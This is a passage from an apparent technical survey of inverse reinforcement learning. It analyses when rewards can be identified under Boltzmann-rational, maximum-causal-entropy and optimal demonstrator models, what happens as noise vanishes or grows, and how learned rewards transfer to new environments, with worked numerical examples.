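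Skalse and Abate also show that a small change in the observed policy does not guarantee a small error in the reward under any of the three models. Suppose a problem's only choice is between two actions whose values differ by 0.01. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the better action with probability 0.5025, and lowering that probability by half a percentage point would make the other action look better. This is a large error by their measure, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards, even though the two actions differ in value by only 0.01.

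*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the result about Boltzmann rationality and learns from data how behaviour relates to reward, instead of assuming a model.

### Why one environment cannot reveal the error

The learner cannot tell from the fit that it has assumed the wrong model. As shown earlier, each noisy model can represent every policy that gives all actions a positive probability, so the highest possible likelihood of the demonstrations is the same under both.

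Suppose an MCE demonstrator has the true rewards of the running example, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has the rewards in the middle column of the first table. Both take L 55.2% of the time and behave identically at A and B. More recordings from this environment would only make the learner more certain of two incompatible rewards. A prior could favour one of them, but only by assigning a higher probability to a reward of 1 at A than to one of 1.693.

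*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about its own method, which assumes an MCE demonstrator. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm still runs normally and returns a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own.

### Testing the models in a second environment

The two models predict different behavior when the environment changes but the reward stays the same. If one of the two equally good actions at A is removed in the running example, the best action there is still worth 1, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes left as often as before. An MCE demonstrator loses its entropy bonus at A, so it goes left 39.7% of the time instead of 55.2%.

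Cao and colleagues give a more general method. They consider two MCE agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy yields an expression for the reward in terms of unknown state values, and equating the two expressions gives one linear equation for each state and action. If the environments differ enough, a condition they call "value-distinguishing", either one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant, or no reward does.

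They aimed to recover the reward, but the second possibility also provides a test, because a model must be wrong if no single reward can produce both policies under it. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 equations and 20 unknown state values. One combination of these values corresponds to the added constant, which the equations cannot determine, so finding the rest takes 19 equations and leaves 31 as checks. The test also works for the Boltzmann-rational model once the learner has subtracted that model's offsets.

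A test needs only one spare equation, so it can succeed even if the reward remains partly undetermined. In the running example, suppose that A's second action now leads to B instead of ending the episode. An MCE demonstrator then takes it more often than the first action, with log-odds of 1.317. The first action still ends the episode, so its value has not changed, and the learner can use it as a reference point to work out how much the value of A has risen:

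- If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, A is worth as much as its best action, so its value has risen by 1.317.
- If it is an MCE demonstrator, the value has risen by log(1 + exp(1.317)) − log 2 = 0.861.

The log-odds of L at S must increase by 0.9 times the rise in value. That increase is 1.185 in the first case and 0.775 in the second. The log-odds actually increase from 0.207 to 0.982, a difference of 0.775, so the learner can reject the Boltzmann-rational model without knowing any of the rewards. The next table gives the corresponding probabilities of L, including those for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

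| True demonstrator | L in the first environment | L in the second environment | Boltzmann-rational prediction | MCE prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 0.552 | 0.727 | 0.801 | 0.727 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.455 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.606 |

With 1,000 recorded episodes in each environment, the mismatch in the first row would be about three standard errors.

### Why a second discount factor is not enough

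Changing only the discount factor might seem an easier experiment, since Cao and colleagues could recover an MCE demonstrator's reward this way. It can't tell the two noisy models apart in any environment, however. Suppose the MCE model explains the policies for discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ with a single reward r. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality has to subtract offsets n₁(s) and n₂(s), which may differ. But it can also raise the state values, by W(s)/γ₁ for the first policy and W(s)/γ₂ for the second, where W is any function of the state that is 0 at terminal states. The two inferred rewards are then

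r(s,a) − n₁(s) + W(s)/γ₁ − E[W(s′)]

r(s,a) − n₂(s) + W(s)/γ₂ − E[W(s′)]

The last terms are identical because the transition probabilities have not changed. The two rewards are therefore equal if W(s)(1/γ₁ − 1/γ₂) = n₁(s) − n₂(s), and some W always satisfies this. The wrong model thus passes the test with a single reward, which the learner may mistake for the true one. The same argument works in the other direction.

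A third discount factor usually resolves the ambiguity, because a single W would then have to account for two differences at once. It doesn't in the running example, where γ affects only the choice at S, so the rewards in the middle column of the first table reproduce the MCE demonstrator's behaviour for every discount factor.

Changing the transitions is therefore the more promising experiment, but it has limits. It cannot reveal a wrong β that is the same in both environments, because the error only rescales the reward. If the demonstrator's β or preferences change between the environments, the learner may reject the right model. In the running example, behaviour at B is a partial check, because the change at A should not affect it. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in the learner's estimates of the policies can have large effects if the equations are nearly redundant. Two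 environments that barely differ would therefore be a weak test.

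## What happens as the noise goes to zero

As β grows, both noisy demonstrators take suboptimal actions less often, and in the limit they act optimally. The ambiguity of the reward, however, changes abruptly in the limit. In the running example, an observer who knows a noisy demonstrator's policy exactly can narrow the six expected rewards down to a three-dimensional set, whatever β is. With an optimal demonstrator, the set has five dimensions. A demonstrator with β = 1,000 therefore seems to be as informative as one with β = 1, and much more informative than one who never errs.

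Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe the reward ambiguity of the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models for any β. Cao and colleagues' theorem on maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators also holds at every positive temperature.

### Exact probabilities and finite recordings

The jump comes from the assumption that the observer knows every probability exactly. With β = 100, a noisy demonstrator takes the worse action at B with probability about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. An observer who knew this number could apply the log-odds rule and recover the gap of 1.2. If the gap were 0.6, the probability would be about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. Both probabilities are practically zero, but the logarithm of the first is twice that of the second. For an optimal demonstrator, the probability is exactly zero with either gap, so the observer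 cannot tell the two gaps apart.

Nobody could learn such a probability from a finite recording. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by the fraction of visits to a state in which the demonstrator takes each action. For a fixed β, this fraction approaches the true probability as the recording grows, so an endless recording would narrow the possible rewards to the three-dimensional set. For a recording of fixed length, the chance of seeing any mistake goes to zero as β grows, and the observer gets the same data as from an optimal demonstrator. How much of the reward can be recovered therefore depends on whether the amount of data or β goes to infinity first.

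### How many choices it takes to measure a gap

Suppose a demonstrator chooses n times between two actions whose values differ by Δ, and the observer knows β. The worse action has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), and its observed frequency has variance p(1−p)/n. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 1/(n p(1−p)). Dividing the log-odds by β gives the gap and divides the variance by β². The inverse of the resulting variance is the information about the gap:

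I(Δ) = n β² p(1−p)

The standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√I. The table shows how many choices the observer needs for a standard error of 0.1 when the true gap is 1.

| β | Probability of a mistake | Choices needed | Expected mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 40,100 | 19,000 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 509 | 137 |
| 2.4 | 0.083 | 228 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 602 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 1 |
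| 20 | 0.000000002 | 120 million | 0.25 |

A larger β helps because the same gap Δ then produces larger log-odds, so a given error in the log-odds means a smaller error in the gap. But a larger β also makes mistakes exponentially rarer, and without mistakes the observer cannot estimate the log-odds. The two effects balance where β²p(1−p) is largest. This happens when (βΔ/2) tanh(βΔ/2) = 1, or βΔ ≈ 2.4, where the demonstrator errs about once in 12 choices.

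The required number of choices grows much faster as β rises above this optimum than as it falls below it. When β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number. Raising β from 10 to 11 more than doubles the number, and raising β from 10 to 20 multiplies it by about 5,500.

The relative error depends only on n and βΔ, so the same numbers apply to any gap that the observer wants to measure to within 10%. At β = 1, measuring a gap of 10 that precisely takes 22,000 choices. No single β is therefore best for every gap in a problem. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the running example, the best β is about 13 for the gap of 0.18 at S and about 2 for the gap of 1.2 at B.

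The last two rows of the table are too optimistic, because the variance formula assumes that the recording contains many mistakes. At β = 10, there is a 37% chance that 22,000 choices contain no mistake, in which case the estimated gap is infinite. At β = 20, the chance is 78% even after 120 million choices. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, the observer needs about 3/p choices, which is 66,000 at β = 10 and 1.5 billion at β = 20.

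### How the feasible set opens up

A recording without mistakes still gives a lower bound on the gap. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 10 takes the better action 1,000 times in a row. If the probability p of the worse action were above 0.0030, such a run would occur less than 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the gap is therefore at least log(0.997/0.003)/10 ≈ 0.58.

Such a recording puts no corresponding upper bound on the gap. Its probability is 0.956 if the gap is 1 and practically 1 if the gap is a million, so it provides almost no evidence for one over the other.

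With the number of choices fixed at 1,000, the lower bound is about 5.8/β, which is 0.058 at β = 100 and 0.0058 at β = 1,000. As β goes to infinity, the observer learns only that the gap is positive, which is all that an optimal demonstrator reveals about an action it avoids.

In a problem with several gaps, the observer loses the largest ones first. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the true rewards of the running example completes 1,000 episodes:

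| β | Gap at S (true value 0.18) | Gap at B (true value 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard error 0.06 | Standard error 0.10 |
| 10 | Standard error 0.009 | Almost certainly no mistakes; lower bound 0.57 |
| 100 | Almost certainly no mistakes; lower bound 0.058 | Almost certainly no mistakes; lower bound 0.058 |

For practical purposes, the feasible set has three dimensions at β = 1, four at β = 10 and five at β = 100. The count of five assumes that some recordings start at A, because at β = 100 the demonstrator no longer goes there from S.

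Ties become easier to detect as β grows. Both noisy demonstrators take each of the two equally good actions at A half the time, whatever β is. After 100 visits to A, the standard error of the estimated difference between their rewards is 0.2 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 100. The observer therefore approaches the one exact equation that an optimal demonstrator provides, that the two actions are equally good, while losing the ability to estimate the other two gaps.

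All these figures assume that mistakes follow the softmax even when they are extremely rare. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 10 also presses the wrong button once in 1,000 choices for reasons unrelated to value. The observer will then infer a gap of about 0.69 at B instead of 1.2, and would infer the same 0.69 if the true gap were 100.

The error bounds that Belomestny and colleagues prove for the least-squares reward become tighter as the temperature falls, but they apply to an error weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each action. In the four-dimensional case described earlier, halving the temperature roughly halves the bound on the weighted squared error, once the recording is long enough. At β = 10, a demonstrator takes an action with a gap of 1 about once in 22,000 choices, so an error of 1 in that action's reward adds only about 1/22,000 to the weighted squared error. The weighted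 error can therefore be small even when the observer knows very little about the actions that the demonstrator avoids.

### Which optimal policy the demonstrators approach

When several actions are optimal, the two noisy demonstrators can approach different policies. Suppose the better action at B has a reward of 1 instead of 1.2. L and R then both have a Q* of 0.9, so the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each half the time at every β and therefore in the limit.

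The MCE demonstrator continues to prefer L. A has two optimal actions, so its soft value is 1 + (log 2)/β, while the soft value of B approaches 1 much faster. The bonus at A shrinks in proportion to 1/β, but the softmax multiplies it by β, so the log-odds of L approach 0.9 × log 2 and the odds approach 2^0.9, or about 1.87 to 1. The probability that the demonstrator takes L rises from 58% at β = 1 to 65% as the noise vanishes.

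For a general rule, let K(s) be the limit of β times the difference between the soft value and the optimal value of s. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

K(s) = log Σ exp(γ E[K(s′)])

where the sum covers only the optimal actions in s. In the limit, the demonstrator takes each optimal action with a probability proportional to exp(γ E[K(s′)]). K(s) is also the largest discounted entropy that any optimal policy can achieve from s.

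The MCE demonstrator thus approaches the optimal policy with the most entropy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for finitely many states and actions. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) identifies the same limit and shows that the reward lost to the entropy term falls exponentially as β grows, whereas earlier bounds fell only in proportion to 1/β.

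A long future can make the split between tied actions very uneven. Suppose one of two optimal actions leads to states that always offer two optimal actions, while the other leads to states with only one. With γ = 0.9, the odds in favor of the first action are 2 to the power 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, or 512 to 1. In a three-state example with the same discount factor, the policy estimated by Jhaveri and colleagues ended up taking only one of the two optimal actions in one state. When there are ties, the policy does not generally become roughly uniform over the best actions at low temperatures, contrary to a remark by Belomestny and colleagues.

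Jhaveri and colleagues get an equal split by using two temperatures. They calculate the soft values at a temperature σ and choose actions at a higher temperature τ, with σ/τ going to zero as both fall. In the example with tied routes, the odds of L are then about 2^(0.9σ/τ), or about 1.06 to 1 when τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01. Setting σ = τ gives the MCE demonstrator and setting σ = 0 gives the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so this method covers the range between the two models.

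Low temperatures also magnify small errors in the values. In another simulation, Jhaveri and colleagues lowered the temperature to 10⁻⁹ and found that, without the second temperature, the computed policies had different distributions of total reward in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. A rounding error divided by such a small temperature can determine which of two tied actions the policy takes.

The uneven split gives an observer no extra information about the sizes of the gaps, because the rule for K depends only on γ, the transition probabilities and which actions are optimal. Two rewards with the same optimal actions therefore lead to the same policy in the limit, including the probabilities of tied actions. Both limits are maximally supportive optimal policies and leave exactly the same ambiguity as the optimal model.

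Without ties, the two demonstrators approach the same policy, though the MCE demonstrator may prefer the wrong action when the noise is high. In the running example with its original rewards, they take action R with the following probabilities.

| β | Boltzmann-rational | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.448 |
| 3.4 | 0.648 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.764 |
| 30 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

R's reward advantage is 0.18 at every β, while L's advantage from its entropy bonus is at most 0.62/β. The MCE demonstrator's most likely action therefore becomes the optimal one at a β of about 3.4. Above that value, an observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the optimal policy.

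However, no β is large enough for every reward. If R were better by only 0.018, the MCE demonstrator would still prefer L up to a β of about 35. If L and R were exactly tied, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude at every β that R is worse, but the inferred gap would shrink in proportion to 1/β, reaching 0.06 at β = 10.

### Nearly random demonstrators

The ambiguity also jumps at β = 0. For every positive β, exact knowledge of the policy narrows the possible rewards in the running example from six dimensions to three. When β = 0, rewards have no effect on behaviour, so all six dimensions remain undetermined.

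With finite data, the loss is slower at the high-noise end than at the low-noise end. When β is small, p(1−p) is close to 1/4, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400/β² choices, or four million at β = 0.01.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator approaches a uniformly random policy as β goes to zero, but an MCE demonstrator need not. In this limit it maximises only entropy, so it still prefers states with more choices ahead. If B had only one action, the MCE demonstrator would take L 65% of the time, whatever the rewards were.

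When behaviour hardly depends on the reward, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, as in the earlier case of two actions whose values differ by 0.01. Skalse and Abate study such errors using the STARC distance between two rewards. They remove shaping and S′-redistribution by replacing each reward with the smallest equivalent one, then scale both results to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

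They call a demonstrator model a δ-perturbation of another if the two produce policies within δ of each other for every reward. The difference could come from a slightly wrong model or from estimating the policy from a limited recording. They prove in Theorem 71 that such a perturbation never causes a reward error larger than ε if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. If two such rewards led to closer policies, a small perturbation could make an observer confuse them.

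By Theorem 72, no continuous demonstrator model meets this condition for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1. Both noisy models are continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. An arbitrarily small error in the policy can therefore lead to almost the largest possible error in the reward.

The proof uses a reward function close to zero and its negative. In the running example, we can get such a pair by multiplying the original rewards by 0.01 and by −0.01. The two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. But a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses almost at random under both, and no action's probability differs by more than 0.006 between them. An observer would need about 60,000 visits to B to tell the two policies apart there by three standard errors.

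Skalse and Abate do not find this example very worrying by itself, because demonstrators are unlikely to have rewards so close to zero and learners are unlikely to infer them. But they show that requiring every reward function to have a certain size does not solve the problem (Theorem 84), because shaping can make a reward function large without affecting behaviour. If we add 4.5 to the reward of L and subtract 5 from both actions at A, the two nearly zero reward functions become large, but they still rank policies in opposite orders and produce almost the same behaviour.

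To work, a restriction must apply to what remains of the reward after removing shaping and S′-redistribution. Suppose the size of this remainder must lie between two fixed positive limits. The possible remainders then form a closed and bounded set, on which different rewards always produce different policies. By continuity, rewards at least ε apart cannot have policies arbitrarily close together, so for every ε there is some safe δ.

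The upper limit is necessary because different rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour when the noise is small compared with the rewards. For example, one choice among three actions might have payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, and another might have payoffs of 2, 0 and 1. At β = 20, a noisy demonstrator takes the first action almost every time in both cases, and each action's probability differs between the two cases by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The STARC distance between the two lists of payoffs is still 0.5. It could not be 1, because that would require opposite rankings, which would have different best actions.

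In the example with rewards multiplied by 0.01, an agent that optimises the opposite reward loses only 0.0108. A demonstrator with the original rewards and β = 0.01 would behave in exactly the same way, but optimising the opposite reward would then lose 1.08, the full difference between the best and the worst policy. A reward is "near zero" in this sense if it is small compared with the noise, so any reward is near zero if the demonstrator is noisy enough.

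## What the learned reward can be used for

Even with unlimited data and the right demonstrator model, a learner can only narrow the reward down to a class and has to pick one member. The choice does no harm if every reward in the class leads to the same result in the intended application. In that case, Skalse and colleagues say that the application tolerates the ambiguity of the data source.

A learned reward can therefore be used to answer some questions but not others. In the running example, three rewards that explain the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour give the actions at A rewards of 1, 0 and −5 respectively. An observer can't tell from them how much the demonstrator enjoys being at A, but can use any of them to work out that R is the best action at S.

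### Planning in the same environment

Potential shaping and S′-redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies by expected return. An observer who models a noisy demonstrator correctly therefore learns this ranking no matter which feasible reward they pick. Skalse and Abate state this for both Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators in Corollary 48.

By their Proposition 49 and Corollary 50, a maximally supportive optimal demonstrator reveals which policies are optimal, but generally not how the others rank. Suppose a commuter can take the train, cycle or drive, and consider two possible rewards:

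| | Train | Bicycle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second reward | 3 | 0 | 2 |

An optimal commuter takes the train every day under both rewards, so an observer cannot tell whether cycling is better than driving. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 and the first reward would cycle on 26% of days and drive on 3.5%, which shows that cycling is better.

The order of the other options doesn't matter to an agent that plans perfectly. But reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, which Skalse and colleagues see as a reason to preserve the whole ranking. If an agent never discovered the train during training, the wrong reward would make it choose the commuter's least favourite option.

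If an agent finds the optimum, almost any data source that Skalse and colleagues study is good enough. An exception is error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour. These reveal which stretch is better but not by how much. When outcomes are random, an agent needs to know how much better one is than another, for instance to choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst.

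### Recordings that miss some states

These results assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. A recording shows it only in the states the demonstrator visits.

For noisy demonstrators, this makes little difference in principle. They eventually take every action, so the only extra ambiguity in an endless recording concerns rewards that no policy could reach (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 3.4). In practice, some actions can take a long time to appear. With β = 100, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the running example visits A about once in 66 million episodes.

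An optimal demonstrator that starts at S never visits A at all. Theorem 3.6 covers this case, and it leaves the rewards at A almost free. The only condition on them is that going left must remain worse than going right:

r(S,L) + 0.9 × (best reward at A) < r(S,R) + 0.9 r(B, better)

One action at A could have a reward of a million, as long as L had a reward below about −900,000. The observer no longer knows that the two actions at A are equally good, so the feasible set has all six dimensions instead of five.

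An agent that starts at S can still use any of these rewards to find the best route, but one that starts at A can't, because the recording doesn't show which action is better there. After watching a noisy demonstrator for long enough, the learner could plan from either state.

### A distance between rewards

The STARC ("standardised reward comparison") distance measures how much two rewards differ in how they rank policies. To compute it, Skalse and Abate replace each reward with the smallest one that shaping and S′-redistribution can turn it into, and then, unless the reward is degenerate, scale the result to length 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two resulting rewards. It ranges from 0, when the original rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

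In the running example, the first step gives the same values as the posterior means found earlier for a Bayesian observer with independent normal priors, because those priors also favour small rewards.

An observer of a noisy demonstrator always infers a reward at distance 0 from the true one. An observer of an optimal demonstrator might infer gaps of 1 at S and 0.5 at B, which puts the learned reward at a distance of 0.55. Other rewards that fit the optimal behaviour come close to a distance of 0.79.

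Skalse and Abate prove that the STARC distance limits how much true return someone can lose by following a misleading reward. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another whose return under the learned reward is at least as high. The loss in true return, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove that some replacement of this kind loses at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance always indicates possible harm. Under the reward at distance 0.55, going right and then taking the worse action at B is better than going left. Someone who made that switch would lose 0.90 of a possible 1.08 in true return.

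### New transition probabilities

Many people want to learn a reward so that they can use it in a new setting. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little in the past, so past behaviour alone could not show how people would respond to a lower one. Using the estimated preferences, the researchers found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

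None of the three demonstrator models guarantees that a learned reward will still work when the transition probabilities change. In the earlier example of the gamblers, the coin is fair, so an observer can learn only that the rewards for winning and losing average 5. Those rewards could be 10 for winning and 0 for losing, 5 and 5, or −495 and 505. If the chance of winning rises to 51%, a bet is worth 5.1 to the first gambler, 5 to the second and −5 to the third. If not betting is worth 0, the third gambler should now refuse to bet.

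The same construction works for any action whose outcome probabilities change. The rewards of the possible next states must have a fixed average under the old probabilities and an average of our choice under the new ones. These two conditions are linear equations in the rewards, and they always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ. Skalse and colleagues conclude in Theorem 4.2 that the new expected reward can be any number for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

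S′-redistribution of the reward doesn't change how any of the three demonstrators behaves, so their demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that differ only in this way. The learned reward may therefore have the wrong optimal policies in the new environment (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 52). By their Theorem 53, every class of indistinguishable rewards contains pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds even if the transition probabilities change only slightly and in only one state.

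Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a robot on a slippery grid, where each move is equally likely to take it straight ahead, diagonally to one side or diagonally to the other. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right has an average reward of 1 under both. On a dry floor, where every move is straight, the robot would go right to maximize the first reward and left to maximize the second.

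### A new discount factor

Changing the discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping. Shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, scaled by γ so that the additions and subtractions cancel after discounting, and they no longer cancel when γ changes.

In the running example, let the learned reward be −4.5 for L and 6 for each action at A, and let it equal the true reward everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, going left is still worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.90, so all three demonstrators behave as before. With γ = 0.95, going left is worth −4.5 + 0.95 × 6 = 1.20 under the learned reward, and going right is worth 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14. An agent that plans with this reward therefore goes left, although under the true reward going right is worth 1.14 and going left only 0.95.

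Theorems 54 and 55 of Skalse and Abate are the discount-factor counterparts of Theorems 52 and 53. They apply whenever there is at least one state where the agent's action affects the next state. Otherwise the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect the best policy.

### How much the worst cases matter

The theorems place no restriction on the size or form of the reward function, so they allow rewards that a sensible learner would probably never infer, such as −495 for a gambler who wins.

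Skalse and Abate reply that the problem affects more than a few strange true rewards. Every class contains rewards that are nearly opposite in the new environment, and no direction on the sphere is less than 90 degrees from both of two opposite directions. Any non-degenerate true reward therefore has an indistinguishable alternative at a distance of about 0.71 or more. Assumptions about the true reward help only if the learner restricts its own guesses in the same way.

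Such limits reduce the possible error. If both gamblers' rewards must lie between 0 and 10, a bet on the 51% coin is worth between 4.9 and 5.1, so the learner can't be far wrong. The more similar the two environments or discount factors are, the more extreme a reward has to be to cause a serious error. With γ = 0.901 instead of 0.95, for example, the reward at A would have to be off by about 180 to make left look better.

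Another natural restriction is to consider only rewards that don't depend on the next state. This rules out S′-redistribution on its own, and with it the examples of the gamblers and the slippery grid. But shaping is still possible, and it can lead an agent to choose the wrong action even when none of the rewards are extreme. One reward that explains the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the running example is −0.18 for L, −1.2 for the worse action at B and 0 for everything else. Suppose L now leads to B and R leads to A. The agent should go left to reach the true reward of 1.2 at B, but an agent using the learned reward goes right to avoid the −0.18 for L.

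This reward is small and simple, and it is what the inversion formula returns if the learner sets every state value to 0. A preference for simple rewards could therefore make this mistake more likely. Skalse and Abate mention a stricter limit that does exclude shaping by allowing only reward functions that reward a single transition, but it works only if the demonstrator's true reward has that form.

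### Wrong beliefs about the old environment

A learner can also make errors in the environment where the demonstrator acted, if it misjudges that environment's transition probabilities or discount factor. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.95 and the true rewards from above, −4.5 for L and 6 at A. It prefers to go left. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and concludes that left is better by 0.06.

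If the learner plans with a discount factor of 0.9, going left is optimal under every reward it could have inferred, but going right is optimal under the demonstrator's own reward. If it plans with 0.95, going left is optimal under some of the rewards it could have inferred and going right under others. So neither discount factor guarantees that the learner will choose the optimal action under the demonstrator's reward.

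Skalse and Abate prove in Theorems 62 and 63 that a wrong belief about transitions or discounting can lead to the wrong optimal policies under all three demonstrator models. They also prove that even a tiny mistake of this kind makes it impossible to guarantee a STARC error below 0.5 (Theorems 73 and 74). As with transfer, the bad cases for tiny mistakes involve very large rewards. They find the result for discounting more surprising than the one for transitions. They note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and may find it hard to establish afterwards which one an agent used.

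### Learning from several environments

Adding outside information is one way to make transfer possible. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) start from a maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator and fix the average reward in each state in advance, as in the anchor rules described earlier. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it in the new environment would carry errors in the estimate directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together and prove that this cancels the leading effect of those errors.

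The method makes better use of the data, but it can't correct a wrong anchor. In the running example, the rule that set one action's reward to zero in each state gave 0.9 to L and 0 to both actions at A. Suppose L now ends the episode immediately and R leads to A. An agent using the anchored reward takes L and earns no true reward, while taking R would have earned 0.90.

Demonstrations from a second environment can replace some of this outside information. Suppose the learner watches the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator before and after the two paths are swapped. R is better by 0.18 before the swap, and L is better by 0.18 after it. The preference follows the destination, whereas a demonstrator who merely disliked L would have avoided it both times. L and R must therefore have equal rewards, and B must be worth 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 more than A.

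These two environments still don't show how good A and B are in absolute terms, because every episode passes through one of them. The learner needs that information if a third environment lets the agent stop at S.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general version of this account for MCE demonstrators whose reward depends on the state and action. Its Theorem 3.7 splits the possible loss in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations in the old environments can't reduce it.

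The proposed algorithm has two phases. It first collects demonstrations from the available environments in rotation, then requests each further demonstration in the environment where it is expected to be most informative. Tests of this algorithm and a version without the first phase used random problems with 20 states and five actions, with 100 demonstrations from sets of ten environments. The environments differed from each other to a similar degree in some sets and unevenly in others. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

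| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, both phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward, second phase only | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, environments in rotation throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy, one environment only | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the demonstrations came from only one environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a copy of the demonstrator's policy. It carried over to new situations only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although such transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward instead of imitating.

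In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the version without the first phase often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In an open maze like this, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. The version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100, and the two-phase algorithm caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations.

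All the demonstrators in these tests were simulated MCE agents, and the learner knew their β and the layout of every maze. The paper also proves that if the demonstrator departs from the MCE model, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far its behaviour falls short of the MCE optimum.
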